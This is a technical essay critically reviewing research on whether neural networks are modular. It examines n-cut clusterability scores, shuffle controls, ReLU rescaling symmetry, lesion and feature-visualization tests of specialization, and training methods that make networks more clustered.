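N-cut adds up one fraction for each cluster, so a cluster of two neurons counts as much as a cluster of a thousand. Suppose two neurons share a connection of weight 1, and all their other connections add up to 0.02. The pair has a volume of 2.02, and only about 1 percent of that comes from connections to other neurons. An algorithm looking for 12 clusters could pick eleven such pairs and put everything else in the twelfth, for a total n-cut of about 0.11. In a perceptron with 1,818 neurons, this score would depend almost entirely on the 22 neurons in those pairs.

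Shuffling can create such pairs. For example, a layer might connect 100 neurons to 100 others, with 20 connections of weight 1 and 9,980 of weight 0.001. In the trained network, the 20 heavy connections link five neurons on one side to four on the other, forming a small core. One cluster can hold the core. The other eleven contain neurons whose connections are all equally weak, and about 91 percent of each cluster's connection weight goes to neurons in other clusters, so the n-cut is about 10.1.

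Shuffling scatters the heavy connections, so most of them join two neurons that have no other heavy connection. Eleven of these pairs can serve as clusters, each with only about 9 percent of its weight on connections that leave the pair, and the n-cut falls to about 1. The trained network is clearly more organized than the shuffled one, but it fails the test badly.

An L1 penalty pushes many weights toward zero and leaves a few large ones, so this could plausibly explain the result of 10.06 against 2.72. The unpruned VGG networks may have failed for the same reason, if their heaviest connections were concentrated in a small share of their channels. De Jong and colleagues found heavy cores of this kind in other trained networks, but nobody seems to have checked for them in these VGG networks.

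Extremely sparse graphs can score well even without heavy pairs. A chain of 100 neurons joined by equal connections has an n-cut of 0.02 when cut in the middle, although no part of the chain is more tightly connected than any other. Bagrow, in *Communities and bottlenecks*, finds that trees and treelike networks also have high Q, the modularity score that Clune and colleagues used. But some sparse graphs, called expanders, have a high n-cut no matter how they are divided. Whether pruning makes a network easier to divide therefore depends on which connections it removes.

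Filan and colleagues retrained the L2-penalized networks whose n-cuts were near zero because of a few disconnected neurons, but they apparently did not screen the shuffled copies in the same way, given the averages of 2.72 and 3.82. Leaving the copies unscreened would make the test harder to pass, so it can't explain the positive results, but it means the large failures are only weak evidence that training had removed structure from those networks.

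### What else shuffling destroys

Shuffling also evens out the total weight of each neuron's connections. In MNIST, the pixels in the corners are almost always black, so their weights get almost no training signal, while the weights of central pixels can grow. A trained network therefore has strongly and weakly connected pixels. In a shuffled copy, every pixel's weights come from the same pool, so their totals are similar.

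If the trained network then has a different n-cut from the shuffled networks, the cause could be clusters or the uneven totals. Uneven totals can lower the n-cut by leaving small groups nearly disconnected, or raise it by concentrating the weight in a core that is hard to cut.

Network scientists often correct for this by asking how much weight two nodes would share if each kept its total but connected at random. In the usual formula, which *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* gives in an appendix, the expected weight between nodes i and j is

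d_i d_j / (sum of all the degrees).

In the network of four neurons from the first section, each neuron has degree 4 and the degrees add up to 16, so the formula gives 1 for every pair. But the formula includes pairs in the same layer, which can never connect. If each input spreads its total weight of 4 evenly over the two outputs, the expected weight is 2. The strong connections are 1 above this and the weak ones are 1 below, so the clusters remain after the correction. The shuffle test of Filan and colleagues does not make such a correction.

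The 2020 preprint included a stricter control, the topology-preserving shuffle. It rearranges only the nonzero weights, so every pruned connection stays pruned and every neuron keeps the same number of connections. This control tests whether the sizes of the surviving weights contribute to the clustering beyond the pattern of which neurons are connected.

The table below uses the results in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* for each pruned network when divided into 4 clusters. The n-cuts are averages over ten networks, and the last two columns show how many of the ten had a lower n-cut than every copy.

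| Images | Dropout | Trained | Topology-preserving shuffle | Ordinary shuffle | Passed topology-preserving test | Passed ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.07 | 2.04 | 7 | 7 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 1.90 | 2.04 | 9 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.99 | 0 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 1.79 | 2.02 | 7 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 0 | 1 |
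| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2 | 9 |

The stricter control reduces the number of passes from 47 of 60 to 25. The largest change is in Fashion-MNIST without dropout, where every network passes the ordinary test and none passes the stricter one. All ten still have a lower n-cut than the average copy, but some copies have an equal or lower one.

With dropout, topology accounts for most of the difference in n-cut between trained and shuffled networks. On MNIST, keeping the topology and shuffling only the sizes of the weights lowers the n-cut from the shuffled value of 2.04 to 1.90, about two thirds of the way to the trained value of 1.84. On Fashion-MNIST, it closes about three quarters of the gap. Pruning evidently removed connections that had made the graph harder to divide.

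Networks trained on MNIST without dropout show the opposite pattern. Their surviving connections are slightly harder to divide into clusters than randomly placed ones, and the networks pass the comparison with shuffled networks only because of the sizes of those connections. The preprint's main text describes topology-preserving shuffles as more clusterable than ordinary ones, but this exception appears in its appendix.

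A network can have clusters and still fail the stricter test. If pruning removes most of the connections between two groups of neurons, the topology-preserving copies inherit that division, so the comparison can miss a real cluster. A control that kept each neuron's total weight but otherwise rearranged the connections would fall between the stricter shuffle, which may preserve too much, and the ordinary one, which destroys too much. The stricter shuffle also doesn't help with unpruned networks such as the ImageNet models, because they have almost no zero weights to hold in place.

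The preprint's p-values may also be too low. With 320 copies, the number that do at least as well as the trained network could be anything from 0 to 320, but the p-values in the tables for individual networks all correspond to multiples of ten. This is very unlikely unless the 320 copies were really 32 different ones, each counted ten times. In that case, the lowest possible p-value would be about 0.03, not the 0.003 in the tables. The 2021 results do not depend on these samples, because they used separate sets of copies and different numbers of clusters.

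### The same function with a different graph

Even a control that preserved each neuron's total weight would rely on the assumption that this total is meaningful, although rescaling a hidden ReLU neuron changes it without changing the network's outputs. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) calls this a neuron-wise rescaling symmetry. Each hidden neuron can be rescaled by a different factor.

For a network with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and biases b₁ and b₂, *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) writes the symmetry as

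W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = αW₂ ReLU(W₁x/α + b₁/α) + b₂,

which holds for any positive α. It adds that failure to respect this symmetry has undermined other measures of networks, including some that describe how flat the error is around a trained solution. N-cut has the same weakness.

Suppose a network has inputs x₁ and x₂, hidden neurons h₁ and h₂, outputs y₁ and y₂, and no biases. The connections along the paths x₁–h₁–y₁ and x₂–h₂–y₂ have weight 3, and the cross connections have weight 1. The natural division is into {x₁, h₁, y₁} and {x₂, h₂, y₂}. Its n-cut is 0.50, the lowest possible for this network.

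Now multiply the incoming weights of h₁ by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. Its incoming weights become 30 and 10, and its outgoing weights 0.3 and 0.1. An input of 1 at x₁ still adds 9 to y₁ through h₁, because 30 × 0.3 equals 3 × 3. But the graph is very different:

| Division | Original | h₁ rescaled | h₁ and h₂ rescaled in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁, h₁, y₁} and {x₂, h₂, y₂} | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
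| {x₁, x₂, h₁} and {h₂, y₁, y₂} | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

The best division now groups both inputs with h₁ and both outputs with h₂, which is unrelated to how the network treats its two inputs. Also dividing the incoming weights of h₂ by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 (last column) lowers the n-cut to 0.02, an almost perfect score, without changing the function the network computes. A larger factor would bring the n-cut arbitrarily close to zero.

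Shuffling does not correct for this, because it spreads the inflated weights of h₁ over the whole layer. The test then compares a network with uneven scales to shuffled copies without them. A trained network could pass or fail partly because of scales that don't affect its outputs.

Real networks are unlikely to be this extreme. Their neurons usually start with weights of similar size, and an L2 penalty discourages lopsided scales because, for fixed outputs, the penalty on a neuron's connections is smallest when its incoming and outgoing weights have the same sum of squares. So the example proves that n-cut can be misleading, but not that it was misleading for the published networks. One could check this by rescaling every neuron to a common standard before measuring, as Filan and colleagues did when they trained networks to be clusterable.

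Another option is to use quantities that rescaling does not change, such as the product of the weights along a path from an input to an output. The path x₁–h₁–y₁ has a product of 9 in all three versions of the example. But listing every path is impractical in a larger network. The perceptrons of Filan and colleagues each have about 34 trillion paths before pruning.

### How large the effect is

A difference that passes the shuffle test is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be tiny. ResNet-50 has an n-cut of 4.125 and its shuffled copies have 4.185, which means that 34.4 percent of the edge weight leaves its cluster in the trained network and 34.9 percent in the copies. A difference this small would hardly help anyone trying to study one cluster at a time.

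ResNet-50's n-cut is low mostly for reasons that its shuffled copies share, and one of these is probably depth. If a network has 48 equally wide layers and all its weights are equal, cutting it into 12 blocks of four consecutive layers gives an n-cut of about 2.8, even though the weights contain no clusters. A deep network can therefore look far more clusterable than a perceptron with four hidden layers only because it has more places to cut between layers. The shuffled copies control for depth, since each has as many layers as the original.

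The effect is larger in perceptrons. Fashion-MNIST networks with dropout and pruning had an average n-cut of about 10.3 before training and 8.1 after, the lowest of the standard image perceptrons. Their shuffled copies have an n-cut of 9.1, so a little over half of the drop remains after shuffling, and the arrangement of the weights accounts for the rest. Without dropout, the arrangement accounts for only about a fifth of the drop.

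Even at 8.1, about two thirds of the edge weight still crosses a boundary between clusters.

### "Clusterable" or "highly enmeshed"

Golechha and colleagues, who called the clusters in ordinarily trained networks "highly enmeshed", used a different measure. They took one weight matrix at a time, divided its input neurons and its output neurons into k clusters each, and calculated

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters)/(sum of all squared weights).

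A weight is inside a cluster if its input and output neurons belong to same-numbered clusters. C is 1 when the clusters are completely separate, and Golechha and colleagues treat 1/k as the value expected by chance.

They found the clusters by adapting spectral clustering to a single layer. They divided each entry of a similarity matrix by the square root of its row total times its column total, then used a singular value decomposition to give each neuron coordinates for k-means. The similarities were either the layer's weights or a measure of how similarly the weights' gradients behaved during training, on the theory that weights belong to the same circuit if they change together. The gradients worked somewhat better, but in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, C was only 0.6 with two clusters, compared with 0.5 by chance.

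They got similar results for Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, before any training to make it modular:

| Clusters | Chance (1/k) | C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 |

With 4, 6 or 8 clusters, the model scores below chance, as if the algorithm had found worse clusters than a random division. The likely cause is a problem with the measurement. The published algorithm runs k-means separately on the input neurons and the output neurons, so the cluster numbers are arbitrary. Input cluster 1 might connect most strongly to output cluster 3, but C would count those connections as lying between clusters.

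With 4 clusters, there are four ways to shift the numbering of the output clusters. Each weight falls inside a cluster in exactly one of them, so the four values of C add up to 1 and the largest must be at least 0.25. A score of 0.240 therefore means that a better matching of the same clusters was available. The Pythia-70m results understate how clusterable the model is, by an unknown amount. The 0.6 for CIFAR-10 could also be too low.

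The chance level is also questionable, because 1/k assumes that the clusters are equal in size. If 72 percent of the neurons on each side are in one cluster and 28 percent in the other, random weights give a C of about 0.72² + 0.28², or 0.6. Without knowing the sizes, one can't tell whether 0.6 is better than chance. Shuffled copies would settle this, since the algorithm could choose uneven clusters in them too.

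Despite these differences, the two groups mostly agree on how separate the clusters are. On a scale where 0 is the share of weight inside clusters that equal-sized random clusters would give and 1 is complete separation, the CIFAR-10 result of Golechha and colleagues is 0.2. An n-cut of 8.1 with 12 clusters is about 0.26, and the shuffled copies' n-cut of 9.1 is about 0.17. All three values are far below 1, though the comparison is rough because C uses squared weights from a single layer while n-cut uses absolute weights from the whole network.

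The two papers therefore differ mainly in emphasis. Filan and colleagues asked whether training arranges the weights into clusters more than chance would, and a small but consistent difference is enough to answer yes. Golechha and colleagues wanted clusters that researchers could study in isolation, and a network that keeps 60 percent of its squared weight inside two clusters doesn't meet that standard, whatever its shuffled copies would score. It is still unknown whether training gave the language model Pythia-70m any relative clusterability, because its results lack a shuffled control.

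## Do the lesion and visualization tests show specialization?

Hod and colleagues tested each subcluster's function by comparing it with random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer. As with the shuffled copies, a subcluster could differ from the random groups for reasons other than specialization. They also summarized the differences in two ways, and the two summaries often conflict.

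### The effect measure

Their main results rest on the Fisher statistic, which uses only a subcluster's rank among its 19 random groups. The effect measure uses the size of the difference instead. If x is a subcluster's score on one of the four measures and μ is the average score of its random groups, then

effect measure = average of 2x/(x + μ) over all subclusters.

A subcluster contributes 1 if its score equals the random average, about 1.33 if its score is twice that average, and about 0.67 if it is half. The contribution is always between 0 and 2. Hod and colleagues chose this formula over the plain ratio x/μ because μ can be zero. They counted x as 0 when it was negative, which happens when a lesion improves accuracy. Values above 1 indicate more importance or coherence, except for output entropy, where values below 1 indicate more coherence.

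The table gives the effect measures for network-wide clustering of the weights.

| Network | Accuracy drop | Class range | Visualization score | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 1.12 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.06 | 1.00 |
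| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | – | – |

In the perceptrons and VGG-16, both the effect measure and the Fisher statistic indicate that the subclusters were unusually important. VGG-16's effect measure of 1.21 would result if lesioning each subcluster did about 1.5 times as much damage, on average, as lesioning one of its random comparison groups.

In the CIFAR-10 networks, the two summaries give conflicting results. The Fisher statistic for accuracy drops is 1.50, well above the 0.98 expected by chance, but the effect measure is only 0.68. For class range, the figures are 2.12 and 0.41. Across all the designs and clustering methods, 19 of the 20 Fisher statistics for accuracy drops are significant. Only 7 of the 20 effect measures are above 1, and only 5 of those are above it by more than two standard errors.

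Most effect measures for visualization scores are slightly above 1. In VGG-16 and VGG-19 they range from 1.04 to 1.10, which means the scores are roughly 9 to 22 percent higher than those of random groups. The only large values, 1.33 and 1.38, come from clustering the CIFAR-10 networks by activity.

### An example with eight subclusters

Suppose a network has eight subclusters. Lesioning any of the first four lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points, and lesioning any of the others has no effect. Lesioning any of the random groups lowers it by about 2 points. The first four subclusters then rank ahead of all their random groups, with a percentile rank of 0.025, and the other four rank behind all of theirs, with a percentile rank of 0.975. This half-and-half pattern gives a Fisher statistic of about 1.86.

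Multiplying the statistic by 2n, or 16, gives 29.7. The probability of a value at least this large under a chi-squared distribution with 16 degrees of freedom is about 0.02, which is below the study's threshold of 0.025. Yet the average rank is 0.5 and the average drop is 2 points, exactly as for random groups. The effect measure is (4 × 1.33 + 4 × 0)/8, or about 0.67, which makes the subclusters look less important than random groups.

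Both summaries are misleading. Reversing the ranking, to test whether the subclusters were unusually *unimportant*, would have given the same Fisher statistic and p-value. The data show that the subclusters are more unequal in importance than random groups are.

The effect measure has the opposite bias. Doubling a score raises a subcluster's contribution by 0.33, while reducing the score to zero lowers it by 1, so uneven scores pull the average below 1. This would happen even for random groups with uneven scores. Values above 1, like those of VGG-16, are therefore more convincing than values below 1. Calculating the effect measure for the random groups too would have given a fairer baseline.

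The class ranges on CIFAR-10 suggest that this bias is large. A subcluster that reaches the random average contributes at least 1, and none contributes less than 0, so an effect measure of 0.41 means at most 41 percent of the subclusters reached the average. Even if all of these ranked first, they would contribute only about 1.5 of the Fisher statistic of 2.12. The remaining subclusters must have ranked about as well as chance or better, even though most had class ranges far below the random average. One explanation is that a few random groups had very large class ranges, which put most of the other random groups below the average too. Ties could also explain it, if many lesions changed nothing.

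Hod and colleagues still count such cases as successes because they need only a few specialized groups, and Filan concedes in his dissertation that not all the groups are important and coherent. This standard is reasonable for a screening method, which saves work even if only some of the groups it picks out are worth studying. But those groups have to stand out because of what their neurons do together, and a group can stand out for simpler reasons.

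### Influential neurons and duplicated neurons

One is that the clustering may sort neurons by how influential they are. Imagine a layer of 16 neurons in which four matter a lot for every image and the other 12 hardly matter. If the four influential neurons form one cluster, lesioning it will do more damage than lesioning almost any random group, because only one of the 1,820 possible groups of four contains them all. The other clusters will tend to rank low, since most random groups include at least one influential neuron. This result resembles the eight-subcluster example, even though no cluster has a distinct function.

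Clustering by weights could plausibly group individually important neurons together, because training can concentrate heavy connections in a small core of neurons. The study matched its random groups to the clusters only by size and layer. Also matching them by how much damage results from lesioning each neuron alone would help rule this out.

Duplication is another possible explanation, which Hod and colleagues address. All the clustering methods tend to group near-copies of a neuron, and a single image can activate all the copies strongly, which makes the group look coherent. The group can also look important. Suppose the 16 neurons consist of four copies each of four feature detectors, and the network needs only one working copy of each. Lesioning all four copies of a detector removes its feature completely, and only 4 of the 1,820 possible groups of four neurons have this effect.

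A cluster of duplicate neurons still has a distinct function, so duplication doesn't refute specialization. But it makes the finding less interesting, because a single neuron could do the same thing. Hod and colleagues hoped to find groups whose neurons do different parts of a larger subtask.

They give two reasons for thinking that redundancy is not the whole explanation. The first is that clustering by activity should find duplicates more easily than clustering by weights, yet the clusters it found were not reliably more important or coherent. That is true overall, but clustering by activity gave much better visualization scores in the CIFAR-10 networks. This exception fits the redundancy explanation, because those networks were trained with dropout, which encourages duplication. The comparison is also indirect, because clustering by weights can find duplicates too.

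The second reason comes from an extra experiment, in which the group trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or an L2 penalty. These networks should have fewer duplicates, and the group reported that they often scored higher on importance and coherence than the regularized networks. The published figures can't support this, because the appendix's lesion and visualization tables give exactly the same Fisher statistics, effect measures and standard errors for the unregularized networks. Two different experiments would not produce 16 matching pairs of results, so one set is almost certainly a copying error. Filan's dissertation repeats the matching results.

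The standard errors suggest which set is missing. For accuracy drops in the regularized networks they are between 0.030 and 0.066, and for visualization scores between 0.004 and 0.011. The duplicated figures have standard errors between 0.003 and 0.007, so they are probably visualization results. If so, the Fisher statistics for visualization scores compare as follows:

| Clustering | Regularized | Unregularized |
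|---|---|---|
| Weights, network-wide | 1.46 | 1.27 |
| Weights, layer-wise | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Activity, network-wide | 2.34 | 1.48 |
| Activity, layer-wise | 2.67 | 1.76 |

All four are lower without regularization, as we would expect if duplicates had produced much of the coherence. The effect measures for clustering by activity also fall, from 1.33 and 1.38 to 1.03 and 1.05. These clusters scored about twice as high as random groups in the regularized networks, but only about 7 to 10 percent higher in the unregularized ones.

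Three of the four Fisher statistics are still above 0.98, so redundancy is probably not the only cause. The unregularized networks were also more accurate (about 90 to 91 percent on the test images, compared with 83 to 87 percent), so the two sets of networks may differ in other ways. But on the most likely reading of the tables, the experiment strengthens the redundancy objection.

### What a lesion can show

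If accuracy falls when a group of neurons is lesioned, this is evidence that the network needed something about that group (necessity). It is not evidence that the group could produce the behavior by itself (sufficiency) or that no other group could do the same job (uniqueness). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats these as separate claims that need separate evidence. Researchers can look for sufficiency by activating a group artificially and seeing whether the expected behavior appears, but according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, this may bypass the computation that would normally activate the group.

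Even the evidence of necessity can be misleading. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 5 for every image. It carries no information, but the next layer has adjusted to receiving that 5, so setting it to zero could disrupt everything downstream. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this kind of damage "spoofing", as distinct from the damage caused by deleting information. Spoofing can make a network treat one input as if it were another, or put later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

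To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's activity with the constant that does the least harm. If M(X) is the model's normal output for input X, and M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, they choose the a that minimizes the average of

loss(M(X, a), M(X)).

Replacing a component's output with any constant deletes all the information the component carries about the input. So if one constant does more harm than another, the extra harm must come from spoofing.

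Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences it had to complete with the right name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, replacing its activity with the best constant caused 11.1 percent as much loss as replacing it with zero, and 33.0 percent as much as replacing it with its average, so most of the apparent damage from zeroing a component was spoofing.

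Zeroing also changed which components looked important, which matters for a test based on ranks. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's activity on a sentence with its activity when the sentence contained different names. The resulting importance rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with those from the best constant, but only 0.59 with those from zeroing.

Hod and colleagues' lesions affect later layers in the same way as setting the neurons' activity to zero. The problem may be milder in their networks than in GPT-2, because zero is a normal value for a ReLU neuron and the CIFAR-10 networks were trained with dropout, which switches neurons off. Lesioning random groups also causes some spoofing, so part of it cancels out in the comparison, but not necessarily all. For example, if the four neurons in a cluster each have an average activity of 1 and a weight of 0.5 to the same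 neuron in the next layer, zeroing all four lowers that neuron's input by 2 on average. In a random group with the same average activity but two weights of 0.5 and two of −0.5, the changes cancel. Repeating the lesions with each neuron set to its average activity instead of zero would show how much this matters.

Lesions can also miss functions. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) identified neurons in the language model BERT whose activity was enough to tell AI-written text from human writing. For five of the six AI text generators tested, fixing these neurons at their average activity lowered detection accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, about the same as fixing random neurons. Other neurons evidently carried the same information. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) concludes more generally that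 a component may be important even if a lesion to it has no effect, because a network may encode the same information more than once. Some of the subclusters that ranked last in the study by Hod and colleagues may therefore have functions that other neurons could take over.

### Necessary for one job or for every job

A group can be necessary without being specialized if every task depends on it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five language models. For each of six tasks, they found the model's "circuit", the set of components that contributed most to its answers. Removing a task's circuit usually did more damage than removing random components of the same number and type, a test much like the one the subclusters passed.

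They then removed the circuits of the other tasks. When the circuits consisted of large components (attention heads and whole blocks of neurons), this did almost as much damage as removing the task's own circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The conclusion also held when they replaced the components' activity with its average instead of zero. With circuits made of individual neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points, so the test can detect specialization when the units are small enough.

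These circuits did not come from clustering, and language models differ from image classifiers in many ways. But the experiment shows that comparing a part with random groups cannot distinguish whether it is used for one task or needed for all of them. The unusually even damage across classes in VGG-16 is at least as consistent with general-purpose neurons as with specialized ones.

### What a high visualization score can show

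The first concern about the visualization score is that its optimized images are artificial and may not show how the network handles real ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) checked this in unmodified networks in *Don't trust your eyes*. They reasoned that if a visualization of a cat detector shows what makes the detector respond to cats, it should activate much the same neurons on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. They therefore measured how similarly a network processed visualizations and natural images, using the similarity between natural images of the same class as an upper limit.

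Geirhos and colleagues found that visualizations mostly took different paths through the network from natural images and usually caused much larger activations. A subcluster could therefore have a high score because of a pattern that never appears in a photograph, and its neurons might have little in common when the network processes real images. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no one can guarantee that visualizations are reliable without already knowing a great deal about the network. They still consider the method useful.

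*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) raises doubts about using the amount of activity as a measure of meaning. It applied feature visualization to a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain area that responds to faces, repeated runs all produced something like a face, but the clearest face was not the image with the highest activity. Researchers can push the optimization toward more natural images, but *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cautions that such hand-designed constraints may introduce biases. Hod and colleagues used no penalty for unnatural images, only random shifts and similar changes to the image during optimization. This avoids some of the bias but lets the images become very unnatural.

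The score also depends on how large the neurons' activities can get. Suppose two neurons can each reach an activity of 10, but no image activates both, so their best total is 10. Two other neurons can each reach only 4, but the same image activates both fully, for a total of 8. The second pair is more coherent, yet the first has the higher score. Rescaling ReLU neurons can create such differences in activity, and it changes the weight graph without changing the network's outputs. Clustering by weights might therefore group neurons with large activities whether or not they respond to related features.

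Dividing the score by the sum of the highest activities that the neurons can reach separately would correct for this. The first pair would then score 10/20, or 0.5, and the second 8/8, or 1. For clusters based only on weights, another useful check would be whether the photographs that activate one neuron in a subcluster also activate the others. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reviews experiments in which visualizations helped people understand neurons, but no more than photographs that strongly activated the neurons did.

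### Features without classes

Even if the visualization scores are reliable, they show coherence in features but not in classes. Whether this is specialization depends on what counts as a part of the task. The color and black-and-white branches in *Branch Specialization* both help to recognize dogs, but it would be odd to conclude from this that they aren't specialized.

The class-based measures are also poor at detecting specialization in broad categories. Class range uses only the most and least affected classes. Suppose lesioning one group lowers accuracy only on animals, by 30 points on each of hundreds of classes, while lesioning another lowers it only on a single class, by 40 points. The second group has the larger class range, even though the first clearly specializes in animals. Output entropy has a similar limitation. If the image that best activates a wheel detector leads a ten-class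 network to assign probability 1/3 each to car, truck and bicycle, the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.1, nearly half the maximum.

The negative results rule out little more than the idea that clusters usually correspond to single classes. But the only remaining evidence for specialization is the visualization score, which cannot distinguish a shared feature that matters for the task from duplication or large activities. A better test would group the images by attributes such as color, texture or the presence of wheels, then check whether lesioning a subcluster affects some groups more than others.

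Hod and colleagues acknowledge that importance and coherence may not be reliable signs of specialization that people can understand, and that a group can have both without being much help in understanding the network. Their method doesn't identify what a subcluster does or how it relates to other subclusters. These are serious limitations for the claim by Casper and colleagues that image classifiers are often locally specialized, because Hod and colleagues define specialization as performing a comprehensible subtask. They identified clusters' subtasks only in the experiment with two half-images.

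## Does making a network more clustered make its clusters more specialized?

Hod and colleagues tested networks whose clusters came from ordinary training. A more direct experiment is to make a network more clustered and see whether its clusters become more specialized, as they should if wiring shapes function. Researchers have tried this with penalties, special starting weights and heavy pruning. Keeping clusters apart has not by itself made them more specialized, but removing every connection the task doesn't need has sometimes made the parts of the task visible in the network's structure.

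### Penalizing networks that are hard to divide

Filan and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The penalty pushes the lowest eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian toward zero. They penalized these eigenvalues instead of the n-cut because the n-cut jumps whenever the clustering algorithm moves a neuron to another cluster, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights.

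A graph made of k disconnected pieces has k eigenvalues equal to zero, and weak connections between the pieces raise them only slightly. The Cheeger inequalities show that, conversely, a small eigenvalue implies a clean cut. For every group of neurons with at most half the graph's volume, take the share of its weight that leads out of the group, and let h be the smallest of these shares. If λ₂ is the second eigenvalue, then

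λ₂/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2λ₂).

The network of four neurons from the first section has a λ₂ of 0.5 and an h of 2/8, or 0.25. If λ₂ were 0.02, h could be at most 0.2, so some group would have at least 80 percent of its weight inside it. The version for k groups uses the kth eigenvalue. The inequalities don't limit the size of the groups, so training could lower the penalty by nearly disconnecting a few neurons.

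Gradient descent needs the rate at which an eigenvalue λ changes with each weight. If the eigenvector assigns the number f_i to neuron i, and no other eigenvalue equals λ, then strengthening the edge between neurons i and j changes λ at the rate

((f_i − f_j)² − λ(f_i² + f_j²)) / (sum of d f² over all neurons),

where d is a neuron's degree. In the four-neuron network, the second eigenvector is 1 for a and c and −1 for b and d, and the sum is 16. The rate is (0 − 1)/16, or −1/16, for a strong edge inside a cluster, and (4 − 1)/16, or 3/16, for a weak edge between clusters. The penalty therefore weakens connections between clusters and strengthens connections inside them, at a third of the speed.

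To keep training from lowering the eigenvalues just by rescaling neurons, the group scaled each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias after every training step so that their squares added up to 2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate.

Computing the eigenvalues was slow, largely because of a coding problem that the group noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. They therefore used small perceptrons, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They trained ten perceptrons with a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues and ten without.

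| Penalty | Pruning | N-cut | Mean of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

In the pruned networks, the penalty reduced the share of edge weight leaving its cluster from 59 to 46 percent and more than doubled the gap between the networks and their shuffled copies. The error rate rose from 6.6 to 10.4 percent, which Filan and colleagues describe as a small loss of accuracy. Before pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but the penalized networks had higher n-cuts than their shuffled copies. The penalty had evidently made the weights so uneven that a random arrangement of them was easier to divide into clusters than the trained network.

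### Starting with clusters

The group's second method takes less compute because it runs only once, before training. It randomly gives each hidden neuron one of c tags, then multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by a factor β < 1 and the weights between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1).

For perceptrons, the group used 10 tags and a β of 0.6, so the two factors are 0.6 and 4.6. About a tenth of the connections between hidden layers join neurons with the same tag, so the average size of the weights stays the same (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1). But the connections between neurons with the same tag now have 46 percent of the total weight instead of 10 percent.

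The clusters were still present after training. After pruning, the MNIST perceptrons had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their shuffled copies and 8.88 for perceptrons with ordinary starting weights. On Fashion-MNIST, the n-cut was 6.27, against 9.07 for the shuffled copies. Test accuracy hardly changed (98.3 percent on MNIST, compared with 98.4).

The method did little in convolutional networks. Before pruning, small ones trained on MNIST had an n-cut of 10.53, just below the 10.66 of their shuffled copies. After pruning, they were less clusterable than the copies. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 failed the shuffle test before and after pruning. One reason may be that the group used a β of 0.8 for these networks, which puts only 28 percent of the starting weight between neurons with the same tag.

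Filan and colleagues did not test the function of the clusters produced by either method. Because the tags are random, the starting clusters are unrelated to the task. During training, the groups might have developed different functions, or every group might have contributed to every part of the task. Running the lesion and visualization tests of Hod and colleagues on these networks would help show which happened.

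### Separating the clusters in a layer

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues did test function. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, their training loss rewards C, the share of a matrix's squared weight that lies inside clusters:

loss = prediction error − λC,

where λ now sets the strength of the reward. They didn't search for clusters first, because starting from clusters that an algorithm had found gave no lasting advantage. They simply divided the neurons of a layer, in order, into four equal blocks.

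This reliably separated the network's connections into clusters. With four clusters, Pythia-70m's C rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two epochs of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model).

The group also trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock. The one-layer transformer solved the task completely even when no weight connected different clusters. It still seems to have learned the same algorithm as an ordinary transformer, which solves this task by representing numbers as waves of certain frequencies. The clustered transformer showed a very similar pattern of frequencies.

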